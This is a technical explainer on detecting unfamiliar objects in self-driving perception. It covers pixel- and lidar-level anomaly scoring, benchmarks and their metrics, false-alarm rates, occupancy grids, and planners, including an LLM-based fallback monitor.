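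This addresses the problem of familiar things in unfamiliar places, though only for objects on the road surface. It would not help with a hand-held stop sign, because the construction worker holding it is in a normal place for a person. Moving an object can also leave unnatural edges or shadows that the network learns to use instead. Mu and colleagues report weaker results on small, isolated obstacles, which they attribute to their method's reliance on context.

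*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps the stand-ins but models the mismatch between them and real anomalies as a source of uncertainty. This should make the detector depend less on the exact objects in its training set, but it still has to generalise from those objects to others.

### Reconstructing the scene

A reconstruction method trains a network on ordinary scenes to compress an image and rebuild it. Since the network never practised on unusual objects, it should rebuild them badly. The score for a pixel is then

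s(x) = (x − x̂)²

where x is the pixel's brightness and x̂ the rebuilt value. To turn such errors into probabilities, *DOODLER* (2021) collects them from familiar and unfamiliar images, fits a statistical distribution to each group, and applies Bayes' theorem to each new pixel.

This method can miss unfamiliar objects because a network can learn to rebuild things in general. To reproduce roads, trees and buildings, it has to encode edges, colours and textures, which also describe a mattress. If it can encode a lot of detail, it may copy the mattress almost perfectly. Developers can force it to compress images more, but then it also blurs familiar details such as road markings, which causes false alarms.

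Another design first labels every pixel with a known category and then generates a new image from the labels alone. This prevents direct copying, because "mattress" is not one of the categories. If the network labels the mattress "road", the generated image shows asphalt in its place.

The difference in brightness can still mislead. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a grey crate at 0.45 lies on asphalt at 0.40. If the rebuilt image shows only asphalt, the crate scores 0.05², or 0.0025. If the rebuilt image also shifts the edge of a white lane marking by one pixel, that pixel changes from 0.9 to 0.4 and scores 0.25, a hundred times higher. Many systems therefore use a second trained network to compare the two images. De Martino and colleagues note that reconstruction methods are still prone to false alarms on complex or repetitive textures.

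### From single pixels to whole regions

Anomaly segmentation marks every pixel that belongs to none of the categories the model was trained on. Early versions took scores designed for whole images and applied them to each pixel. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) found that the methods that worked best on pixels were not necessarily the ones that worked best on whole images.

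Pixel scores tend to be noisy along boundaries. At a kerb, a network often gives both "road" and "pavement" middling scores, so a method based on the highest score flags a thin line of pixels along the whole street as unfamiliar. Mask-based networks reduce this noise by first finding regions and then labelling each one as a whole. *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation* (2023) describes this separation.

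Such a network contains a fixed number of learned vectors called queries. Query n produces a mask M_n, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for belonging to its region, and a probability P_n,k that the region is of category k. The score of a pixel for category k is

L_k = Σ P_n,k M_n

summed over the queries. Nayal and colleagues found that most queries specialise in one category and work almost like separate yes-or-no detectors. When they left only one query active, its category usually scored about as well as before. The exceptions were rare categories such as trains, trucks and buses.

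They therefore define an unknown pixel as one that all the known categories reject, which gave RbA its name:

RbA = −Σ tanh(L_k)

The function tanh keeps each term between 0 and 1. The table compares this score with one based only on the highest L_k, for a network with three categories.

| Pixel | Category scores L_k | 1 − highest score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | (0.98, 0, 0) | 0.02 | −0.75 |
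| Kerb | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | −0.92 |
| Unknown object | (0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.90 | −0.20 |

The highest-score method rates the kerb halfway between familiar and anomalous because the kerb gets two moderate scores instead of one high score. RbA adds those two scores together, so it rates the kerb as even more familiar than the middle of the road, and only the unknown object stands out.

Mask2Anomaly, another mask-based method from 2023, adds training that separates the masks of known regions from those of regions standing in for unknown objects. Both methods miss an object if a query confidently assigns it to a known class, such as when a network classifies a shopping trolley as a vehicle. Masks are also better suited to objects with clear outlines, which most road obstacles have but an oil spill may not.

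### Pretrained features and image-text models

Cityscapes contains only a few thousand training images, so training on it alone gives a network limited information about which inputs are unusual. Recent methods start from networks trained on far larger datasets.

He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, built on Mask2Anomaly, which they found often flagged normal trees and sky. They added CLIP, a network trained on images and captions so that a picture and a matching text get similar vectors. Their score is

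s = 1 − max over k of (0.7 S_conf + 0.2 S_text + 0.1 S_img)

S_conf is the segmentation network's confidence in category k at that pixel. S_text is the similarity between the pixel's features and a text prompt for the category, and S_img is the similarity between the whole image and that prompt. S_img is the same for every pixel, so it can indicate that a scene probably contains sky but not where the sky is.

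Suppose the network labels a pixel of a strange cloud as sky and a pixel of a cow as car, each with a confidence of 0.5. If the text similarity is 0.9 for the cloud and 0.1 for the cow, and the image similarity is 0.3 for both, the OOD scores are 0.44 for the cloud and 0.60 for the cow. The text similarity separates two pixels that the network's confidence alone could not. But if the network's confidence that the cow is a car rises to 0.95, the cow's score falls to 0.29, below the cloud's. Text therefore helps mainly when the network is already unsure.

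He and colleagues set the three weights by hand using several datasets, which they call a limitation. In their results on a benchmark of small obstacles, average precision rose from 46% to nearly 70%, but the false-alarm rate almost doubled at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) selects suspicious patches of road, uses CLIP to check each one, and sets the score of every pixel in a confirmed patch to 0.99. This makes real obstacles stand out, but if CLIP wrongly confirms a patch, the result is a false alarm with the same high score.

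Mu and colleagues avoid the delay of running a second large model by adding a small branch to the segmentation network. The branch has its own queries, which attend directly only to patches where the original network's highest category score is below 0.9. They may therefore not correct the original network's most confident errors.

Large pretrained networks aren't enough on their own to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) used one without further training and reached an average precision of 50% on RoadAnomaly, compared with 90% for RbA.

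Video provides more evidence than a single image, because a real obstacle usually appears in consecutive frames, while a random error may not. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) adapts SAM 2, a pretrained model that outlines objects in video, to mark obstacles consistently over time. Comparing frames can't reveal a systematic error, though, since a network that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle may do so in every frame.

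### How PixOOD scores a road scene

Suppose a wooden crate has fallen into the lane and the network has no category for crates. PixOOD processes the camera image in five steps:

1. It resizes the image so that the longer side is 1,792 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image twice as wide as it is high gives 8,192 patches.
2. DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without human labels, turns each patch into 1,024 numbers. Vojíř and colleagues leave this network unchanged. They interpolate between neighbouring patches to get a finer grid before scoring.
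3. For each known category, such as "road", a small trained network computes a category score l. The software also measures the distance d to the category's nearest prototype. Each patch now has a pair of numbers z = (l, d) for each category.
4. The software computes a likelihood ratio r(z) = p(z | familiar) / p(z | unfamiliar). The familiar distribution is a Gaussian fitted to training patches. The unfamiliar one is a very wide Gaussian centred on zero, because there is no data to fit it to.
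5. It looks up F(r), the share of familiar patches whose ratio is r or lower. The OOD score is 1 − F(r).

For example, suppose road patches have an average category score of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and an average distance of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, while the unfamiliar Gaussian has a standard deviation of 50 for both. A patch of asphalt with z = (9, 22) has a ratio of about 270. Nearly 80% of road patches have a lower ratio, so its OOD score is about 0.2.

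A patch of the crate with z = (3, 36) has a ratio of about 0.0003. Fewer than one road patch in a million has a ratio that low, so its OOD score is above 0.999999. An engineer who accepts false alarms on 5% of familiar patches would set the threshold at 0.95, and the software would flag the crate.

The result also depends on which categories count as familiar. If the list includes all 19 Cityscapes categories, the software can take the lowest OOD score among them, so that it flags a patch only if the patch fits none of them. If the list contains only road and pavement, the software flags everything else, including ordinary cars. That version could detect a fallen rider without recognising a person, but other software would then have to separate unexpected objects from normal traffic. Vojíř and colleagues got their best results on the road surface with only road and pavement on the list, whereas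 a single model of all categories worked better for whole images.

PixOOD was originally too slow for a car. De Martino and colleagues measured about 4 images a second on a small computer of the kind vehicles carry, even with a smaller version of DINOv2 and images 640 pixels wide. They raised the speed to 75 images a second, three times their target, by calculating the scores in advance for a grid of 200 by 200 values of z per category and running every step on the graphics processor. The detector raised many false alarms away from the road when they scored the full image.

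### Scoring lidar points

A lidar network can label each point with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. Like an image network, it produces category scores and features, so engineers can apply the same energy, distance and disagreement formulas to each point. Lidar measures shape directly and works in the dark, so a grey crate on grey asphalt may be easier to find in lidar data than in a camera image.

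Small objects are difficult to detect with lidar because they return few points. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, a crate 50 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres high returns about 15 points at 20 metres. At 50 metres, the rows of points are 35 centimetres apart, so the crate returns about three points, or none if it lies between two rows.

A simpler approach can detect objects that annotators never labelled, because it needs no categories. The software estimates the ground surface, removes the lidar points on it, and groups the remaining points into obstacles. It misses holes and flat debris, and can miss a person lying on the road. It can also mistake spray or exhaust fumes for a solid object, because they return points too. Mu and colleagues mention related methods that estimate depth from a pair of cameras instead of lidar.

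### Why no detector works for every shift

All these methods train mainly on familiar data and then have to recognise something else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this is possible in principle. In their setting, the training data comes only from a familiar distribution D_in, but in use the inputs come from a mixture:

D = (1 − π) D_in + π D_out

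The learner is given neither the unfamiliar distribution, D_out, nor its share of the inputs, π. Detection is learnable if there is an algorithm whose error approaches the lowest its type of model can achieve as the training data grows, for every combination of D_out and the familiar distribution, D_in, under consideration.

Fang and colleagues prove that if any combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is allowed, detection is not learnable for any model that can do more than label every input the same way. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose 1% of familiar patches and 20% of unfamiliar ones look like a dark smudge on the road. If 10% of all patches are unfamiliar, 1,000 patches will include 9 familiar smudges and 20 unfamiliar ones, so flagging smudges makes fewer errors than ignoring them. If only 1% are unfamiliar, there will be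 about 10 familiar smudges and 2 unfamiliar ones, so ignoring them makes fewer errors. More familiar training data can't settle which choice is better, because it doesn't show how common unfamiliar patches are.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap could contain unfamiliar inputs or familiar ones that the fleet hasn't recorded yet. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

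A digital camera meets that condition, but this hardly helps, because there are about 10^15,000,000 possible colour images of 2048 by 1024 pixels. In the simplest case, with one familiar category, the model must also be able to represent almost every way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition to let the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Several of the negative results then become positive, but detection is sometimes still unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

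These theorems mean that no detector can be guaranteed to work for every possible shift, though a particular detector may still detect crates on a particular road. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms, and find that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data.

Because information about unfamiliar inputs is missing, a working detector has to assume something about what they look like. Outlier training is based on the assumption that they resemble the stand-ins used in training. PixOOD uses no outliers, but its wide Gaussian is still an assumption about where unfamiliar patches will fall. Such assumptions work well for a crate on bare asphalt. A fallen rider is harder to detect if the detector treats people as familiar, because only the posture is new.

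## How reliable are these detectors?

Researchers have to test detectors because no theorem guarantees that one will work on a given road. The tests need images of objects outside the categories the network was trained on, and ordinary driving produces very few. Most tests therefore use objects that researchers placed on a road, pasted into a photograph or added to a simulation.

### How the tests were built

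The first public test of this kind was *Lost and Found* (2016), by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues at the carmaker Daimler and two universities. They filmed pallets, balls, tyres and other small hazards in 13 street settings, using a pair of cameras that together measure depth. They also counted children and bicycles as hazards, although a network trained on Cityscapes already has categories for both.

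In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) removed images of children and bicycles and relabelled the rest. For a second test, they pasted animals, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects into Cityscapes photographs.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that the light on an object pasted into an image may come from the wrong direction, so a detector can find the edit instead of the anomaly. For their StreetHazards test, they put 250 3D models into simulated towns, where the software renders each model with matching light. The models include whales, pirate ships and a zeppelin, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes and positions may be unrealistic.

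*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs, divided into two tracks. In the anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, an anomaly is anything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes categories, wherever it appears. In the obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, an obstacle is any object on the road, familiar or not, and pixels outside the road don't count. A rider who has fallen onto the road would be an obstacle in the second track but not an anomaly in the first, because "person" is a Cityscapes category.

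*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) outlines every object separately in three of these image sets, so a flock of sheep counts as dozens of objects instead of one region. *Spotting the Unexpected* (STU; Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) is a test for lidar. Two people watched for traffic on a quiet road while a third put down chairs, buckets and other objects, and a fourth drove towards them. This gave 68 recordings, and several hours of ordinary driving added two more with objects already on the road. The test doesn't count crashes or odd behaviour by other drivers as anomalies.

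| Test | Year | What counts as an anomaly | Test images | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | Small hazards on the road, including children and bicycles | 1,068 | Real, staged |
| Fishyscapes Static | 2019 | Objects outside the Cityscapes categories | 1,000 | Pasted in |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 2019 | The same | 275 | Real, staged |
| StreetHazards | 2019 | 250 models absent from training | 1,500 | Simulated |
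| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | Anything outside the Cityscapes categories | 100 | Real, from the web |
| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | Any object on the road | 327 | Real, staged |
| OoDIS | 2024 | Each object in three earlier sets | 787 | Real |
| Spotting the Unexpected | 2025 | Hazardous objects absent from training | 8,022 lidar scans from 51 drives | Real, nearly all staged |

### What average precision and FPR95 measure

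Two fractions describe how well a detector does at a given threshold:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of anomalous pixels the detector flags, FP is the number of ordinary pixels it flags, and FN is the number of anomalous pixels it misses. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it covers every threshold. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels flagged at the threshold that gives 95% recall.

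A detector that scores pixels at random gets an average precision equal to the share of anomalous pixels. That share is 0.3% in the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found and about 14% in RoadAnomaly21, where the anomalies are often large. An average precision of 40% is therefore a much better result on the first test than on the second.

FPR95 doesn't depend on the share of anomalous pixels, so a low value can still mean many false alarms when those pixels are rare. In RoadObstacle21, ordinary road pixels outnumber obstacle pixels by more than 300 to 1. A detector with an FPR95 of 0.8% flags nearly three ordinary pixels for each obstacle pixel it finds.

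### Why pixel scores favour large objects

Suppose a test set contains a cow covering 38,000 pixels and five boxes covering 400 pixels each. A detector that marks the whole cow and none of the boxes has a pixel recall of 95% but misses five of the six objects.

Distance has the same effect, because an object's area in the image falls with the square of its distance. In images from the Lost and Found camera, a box 40 centimetres wide and high covers about 2,100 pixels at 20 metres and 130 at 80 metres. The box therefore counts a sixteenth as much in a pixel score at 80 metres, although detecting it at that distance gives the car more time to brake.

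Whole-object scores count each object or connected region once, whatever its size. Chan and colleagues treat a region as found if the flagged pixels overlap it sufficiently, and then compute

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

where the letters now count regions instead of pixels. The best detector in their first results, which used stand-in outliers in training, had a pixel average precision of 85.1% on RoadObstacle21 and an FPR95 of 0.8%. When they required an overlap of more than one half, it found 211 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms in 327 images.

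OoDIS reports results by object size using AP50, an average precision over objects that counts an overlap of at least half as a hit. Mask2Anomaly, one of the mask-based networks, had an AP50 of 48% for objects above 10,000 pixels and under 3% for those below 1,000. UGainS, which passes suspicious points to a large pretrained segmentation model, reached 20% on the small objects but also produced many false detections, according to Nekrasov and colleagues.

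### First results and later ones

The table gives the highest average precision in the first results for each test, with the other scores of the same detector.

| Test | Year | Average precision (pixels or points) | FPR95 | Whole-object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 2019 | 62.1% | 17.4% | – |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 2019 | 34.3% | 47.4% | – |
| StreetHazards | 2019 | 10.6% | 26.5% | – |
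| RoadAnomaly21 | 2021 | 85.5% | 15.0% | 34.5% (F1) |
| RoadObstacle21 | 2021 | 85.1% | 0.8% | 54.2% (F1) |
| OoDIS | 2024 | – | – | 25.2% (average precision over objects) |
| Spotting the Unexpected | 2025 | 5.2% | 58.1% | 8.8% (panoptic quality) |

The F1 values are averages over several overlap thresholds. Panoptic quality combines an F1 score with how closely the flagged points match each object.

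Detectors now score close to the maximum on pixel-level tests with large anomalies. In 2025, Vojíř and colleagues reported an average precision of 95% for PixOOD on two road benchmarks, one of which was later expanded into RoadAnomaly21. Scores are lower for small obstacles, where a 2026 method by He and colleagues reached just under 70%. On tests that score whole objects, detectors were far from the maximum when the tests were introduced.

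The best detector also depends on the metric. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method ranked first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard for FPR95 and F1, but fourth for average precision.

The first lidar scores were much lower than the camera scores. Only a few dozen of the about 100,000 points in a scan belong to an anomaly, which partly explains the low average precision, but FPR95 was poor too. RbA reaches an average precision of 90% on RoadAnomaly with a camera but got 0.8% on lidar, with an FPR95 of 100%. In one scan, the network confidently labelled a chair in the road as a vehicle.

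Much of the gap in the table probably comes from the years of work on camera methods, so it doesn't show that lidar is the worse sensor for the task. Nekrasov and colleagues adapted methods designed for images and left out a change that RbA makes to the network. Their best lidar method, an ensemble of three networks, still had a lower FPR95 than the ensemble that Chan and colleagues tested on camera images in 2021, whose FPR95 was 91% on RoadAnomaly21 and 77% on RoadObstacle21. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) use the same test for newer lidar methods, so lidar can do at least as well as the first scores.

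The lidar test is also easier than real driving in that it only scores objects within 50 metres that return at least five points. If a detector misses a crate that returns three points, the test doesn't count it as a miss.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 frame in 100,000 contains a real anomaly, and a detector catches 95% of those frames and flags 1% of ordinary ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is right is

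(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00095

or about 1 in 1,050. In 100,000 frames, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones. At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm every ten seconds for nearly three hours. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 ordinary frame in 105,000.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on what counts as an anomaly. Waymo's reviewers kept about 1 mile in 3,100 as long-tail driving. If anomalies made up the same share of frames, about 1 alarm in 34 would be correct.

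Average precision doesn't reveal this problem, because nearly every image in the camera tests contains an anomaly. Blum and colleagues removed the Lost and Found images without anomalies. If the detector with an FPR95 of 0.8% on RoadObstacle21 kept that rate on a road where 1 frame in 100,000 had an obstacle, only about one flagged pixel in 270,000 would belong to an obstacle.

The assumption that a detector flags only 1% of ordinary frames may also be optimistic. The same detector raised about one false alarm for every two images at the threshold Chan and colleagues used. Pinggera and colleagues' 2016 method covered an average of about 40% of each obstacle at a setting that gave three false detections per frame.

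### Tracking over time and watching only the car's path

One remedy is to raise an alarm only if the detector flags something in three consecutive frames. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to one in a million (0.01³). The detector would still catch 86% of anomalies that stay in view (0.95³), and about nine in ten alarms would be correct.

But many errors, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, recur from frame to frame. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, tracking over three frames reduces the false-alarm rate only from 1% to 0.64% (0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8). About 1 alarm in 750 would then be right, hardly better than without tracking.

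Another remedy is to ignore alarms outside the car's path. If false alarms are spread evenly across the image and the path takes up 5% of it, the false alarm rate falls to 0.05%. About 1 alarm in 54 is then correct, provided that all the real anomalies are in the path. Adding the three-frame rule improves this to about 1 in 38, assuming errors recur as before.

These figures are illustrative, and the first results on the main benchmarks don't measure the gain from tracking. Spotting the Unexpected consists of continuous recordings, but its first tests used single scans. Some indirect evidence suggests that watching only the road helps. Maximum softmax probability, the simplest score, had an FPR95 of 72% on RoadAnomaly21, which evaluates full scenes, and 17% on RoadObstacle21, which evaluates only the road. The two datasets also contain different images, so the restriction to the road may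 explain only part of the improvement.

Ignoring everything outside the path is risky, because a deer on the verge can be in the lane two seconds later. The software also has to locate the road correctly. If it labels an obstacle at the kerb as pavement, it may exclude the obstacle from the area it checks.

### Different streets, weather and light

Covariate shift can make a detector flag harmless things. One method that Chan and colleagues tested learns which network features are common in Cityscapes and flags the uncommon ones. The method's average precision was 61.7% on Lost and Found, which Daimler filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, which has more varied road surfaces. It flagged about 11,000 false regions on RoadObstacle21, or 34 per image.

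Blum and colleagues saw a similar problem in Lost and Found, whose car parks and industrial streets look unlike most of Cityscapes. Several detectors raised false alarms where the scene looked different. The segmentation network often mislabelled the same places, so the alarms were often a correct sign that the labels were unreliable. But a planner that treated each alarm as an obstacle would brake on an empty road.

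The evidence about bad weather and darkness is thinner. RoadObstacle21 includes some snow and night scenes, but Chan and colleagues left another 85 images of night and extreme weather out of their experiments because the shift was too large. All the methods they tried on an Indian dataset of small obstacles, which includes some poorly lit scenes, did badly. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises existing tests for concentrating on city streets like those in Cityscapes, and proposes a new benchmark, ComsAmy, with more varied weather and scenes.

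A change of place and sensor can also make a network worse at recognising familiar objects. A lidar network trained only on SemanticKITTI, a labelled set of German street scans, scored 61.9% for panoptic quality on that dataset. It scored 42.8% on a drive recorded for Spotting the Unexpected with a different car and a lidar with twice as many beams. Adding training data from the new setup raised the score to 52.7%. Nekrasov and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that the gap between the datasets is small, but the initial drop of 19 points seems large for objects the network had learned.

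### Can known anomalies stand in for unknown ones?

A benchmark can only include objects that its designers thought of, so a high score might be a poor guide to how a detector will handle an unexpected object, such as one that has fallen off a lorry. Chan and colleagues warn that their images come nowhere near representing every type of anomaly and can't be used to certify a system for the road.

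Even a perfect score on a small test leaves a lot of doubt. A detector that finds all 31 types of obstacle in RoadObstacle21 could still miss about 9% of the types that end up on roads, even if the 31 were a random sample. A detector with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of finding all 31. The researchers did not choose the types at random, so the result is even less certain. Counts of the types in a dataset also vary. For Lost and Found, Pinggera and colleagues count 37, *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts 42, and Chan and colleagues count nine in the test images.

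A public test also encourages developers to tune their methods to the objects in it. Blum and colleagues argue that once the anomalies are known, nobody can distinguish a detector of unfamiliar objects from a classifier trained to recognise those particular objects. Pretrained networks add to this problem. A cow is an anomaly relative to Cityscapes, but a network pretrained on a huge collection of photographs has very probably been trained on many images of cows.

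Chan and colleagues keep their benchmark's correct labels secret and score submissions on their own servers. Blum and colleagues went further and asked developers to submit their software, which they planned to run every three months on objects newly collected from the web. Between March and June 2019, they changed both the objects and the way they blended them into the photographs. The average precision of their own best method fell from 79% to 42%, while that of a simpler one rose from 53% to 57%. Blum and colleagues attribute the drop, which a fixed test would not have exposed, to their method's sensitivity to visual appearance.

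The obstacle track avoids part of the objection because it doesn't require anyone to define the unknown. A detector passes if it finds whatever is on the road, so familiar objects are valid test cases too. But the images include only a selection of the objects that could appear on a road.

Benchmark results are also stronger evidence of failure than of success. If a detector misses a chair on a quiet road at 30 metres, its developers have found an important weakness, even though chairs are a poor sample of all possible debris.

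The most direct test of these detectors would use anomalies that nobody planted. Nekrasov and colleagues got two recordings of such anomalies from several hours of driving, so collecting a few hundred might take several hundred hours or more. A large robotaxi fleet drives that much in a day, so its operator could build the test, but people would have to search the recordings by eye, as SearchAD's annotators did.

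## What can a car do about something it cannot identify?

A car can avoid an object without identifying it. If the software detects that something is blocking part of the lane, the planner can stop the car or steer it around the object, whether the object is a crate, a mattress or a fallen rider. Identification matters more when the planner has to predict whether the object will move or determine whether it is solid.

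### Marking space as occupied

Lidar clustering software groups points above the ground that are close together, for example within 30 centimetres, into obstacles. Each obstacle has a position and a size but no category.

A pair of cameras can find obstacles without lidar. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and its distance is

Z = fB / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. If f is 2,000 and B is 0.2 metres, a crate 50 metres away shifts by 8 pixels. Suppose the crate is 30 centimetres high and the cameras are 1.5 metres above the road. Without the crate, the line of sight past its top edge would reach the road at 62.5 metres, where the shift is 6.4 pixels. The difference of 1.6 pixels reveals the crate. For a plank 10 centimetres high, the difference is only about half a pixel, which measurement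 error can easily hide.

In a 2016 test by Pinggera and colleagues, a stereo method covered less than half of each small obstacle on average.

Software can combine such measurements in an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that each one is filled. Suppose a cell starts at 50%, and three readings each indicate a 70% chance that it is filled. If their errors are independent, the odds multiply to (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the probability rises to 93%.

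In occupancy prediction, a network estimates which cells of a 3D grid around the car are filled, often from camera images alone. Its training labels can come from lidar, so annotators don't have to name every object. Some networks also predict how the contents of each cell will move. But a network may still mark a filled cell as empty if the object in it is unlike anything in its training recordings.

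A planner can use the grid without any labels. Suppose a crate half a metre wide lies in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. The filled cells leave 1.5 metres on each side, too little for a car 1.8 metres wide. The planner moves into the next lane if the cells there are empty, and otherwise brakes. Stopping from 50 km/h with gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes about 32 metres, so the grid has to show the crate before the car gets that close.

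The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco used this kind of information to brake, but too late to make much difference.

### When shape misleads

An occupancy grid may mark steam from a manhole, spray behind a lorry or a drifting plastic bag as solid. More readings don't necessarily help, because the steam is there in every scan. The errors are therefore not independent, and the estimated probability that the space is occupied still climbs towards 100%.

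A car may fail to detect floodwater because the surface is as flat as a road, and software that removes the ground from the sensor data may remove the water too. Water can also reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, which leaves a gap in the data. Neither lidar nor stereo cameras measure how deep the water is.

Shape also doesn't show what an object will do next. A child and a rubbish bin of the same height can fill the same cells beside the road. A car can pass the bin at 50 km/h with a metre to spare, but a child who runs out at 3 metres a second covers that metre in a third of a second. By the time the grid shows movement, the planner has very little time to react. In Tempe, Uber's system detected the woman in good time but failed to predict that she would cross. Occupancy therefore works best as a backup to recognition, especially for stationary objects.

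### Choosing the plan that the most pessimistic model accepts

Another approach is to look for a plan that remains reasonable even if some of the software has misunderstood the scene. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of networks to imitate an expert driver. Each network k estimates log q_k(y | x), a score for how likely an expert would be to take path y in scene x. The planner then chooses

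y* = arg max over y of min over k of log q_k(y | x)

The planner finds the lowest score that any network gives each path, then picks the path whose lowest score is highest. It also takes the destination into account.

Suppose three networks score three ways of responding to an unfamiliar object in the lane:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
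| Keep going | −1 | −1 | −8 | −3.3 | −8 |
| Swerve left | −2 | −9 | −3 | −4.7 | −9 |
| Slow down | −4 | −3 | −4 | −3.7 | −4 |

A planner that averages the scores keeps going, because two networks assign that action a high likelihood. The pessimistic planner slows down, because none of the networks assigns slowing down a very low likelihood.

Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one simulated town and tested them on hills, roundabouts and oddly angled turns that the town didn't have. On roundabouts, the pessimistic planner completed only 42% of its trips without a violation or accident, compared with 38% for averaging and 20% for a single network of the same type. On hills, averaging completed 97.5%, the pessimistic planner 87.5% and the single network 70%. Using several networks apparently made more difference than choosing between pessimism and averaging.

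The spread of the scores can also serve as a warning. In the table, their variance is 10.9 for keeping going and 0.2 for slowing down. Filos and colleagues examined 50 crashes for each method and found that this variance, measured four seconds before the crash, was a useful indicator of trouble. In another experiment, the car received instructions from an expert whenever the variance passed a threshold, and learned from them. Its success rate rose with the number of instructions, but the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which is always available and responds at once.

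Judging each path by the lowest score that any network gives it can't correct an error that all the networks share, such as treating strollers as background. Adding networks can also make the planner reject a growing number of ordinary paths, because each extra network can lower a path's lowest score but can't raise it.

### A fast alarm and a slower language model

Some scenes are misleading even though the car identifies every object correctly. A lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights is one example, and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign is another. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, proposed a monitor for such scenes that works at two speeds:

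1. An object detector describes the camera image in words, and a small language model turns the description into a list of numbers, e.
2. The software compares e with the lists eᵢ from earlier, uneventful operation. The anomaly score is s = −max (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ||e|), which is high if nothing similar has happened before. The alarm threshold is the level that 95% of ordinary observations stay below.
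3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a larger language model reads the description and decides whether to continue or which fallback to use.
4. While the larger model works, the planner follows a path from which the available fallbacks remain reachable. This usually means slowing down.

The last step is necessary because the larger model can take several seconds. Sinha and colleagues timed the parts on a small onboard computer, with the larger models running remotely. The last column shows how far a car would travel in that time.

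| Part | Average time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and small language model | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 s | 262 m |

These models are several generations old, and current ones may respond faster. But a reply over a mobile network can always arrive late, so the planner still needs an upper limit on the delay. Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will reach the chosen fallback if the reply arrives within that limit, the model of the vehicle's motion is correct, and at least one fallback is reachable at the start. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, their planner reached the chosen fallback every time, compared with 23% of the time for an earlier planner that did not account for the delay.

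The proof doesn't cover anomalies that the fast alarm misses or bad decisions by the larger model. In a test on written descriptions of scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 failed to intervene in 11% of the hazardous scenes and intervened in 10% of the harmless ones.

For cars, Sinha and colleagues tested only detection, in a driving simulator. Their best fast alarm caught 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary observations, but it used the simulator's own list of objects, so the result doesn't account for perception errors. A version that worked directly from images caught 86%, also with 5% false alarms. When its stored experience came only from routes without anomalies, false alarms rose to 57%, because it flagged harmless differences in how a new route looked. Such differences, called covariate shift, also cause problems for many other detectors.

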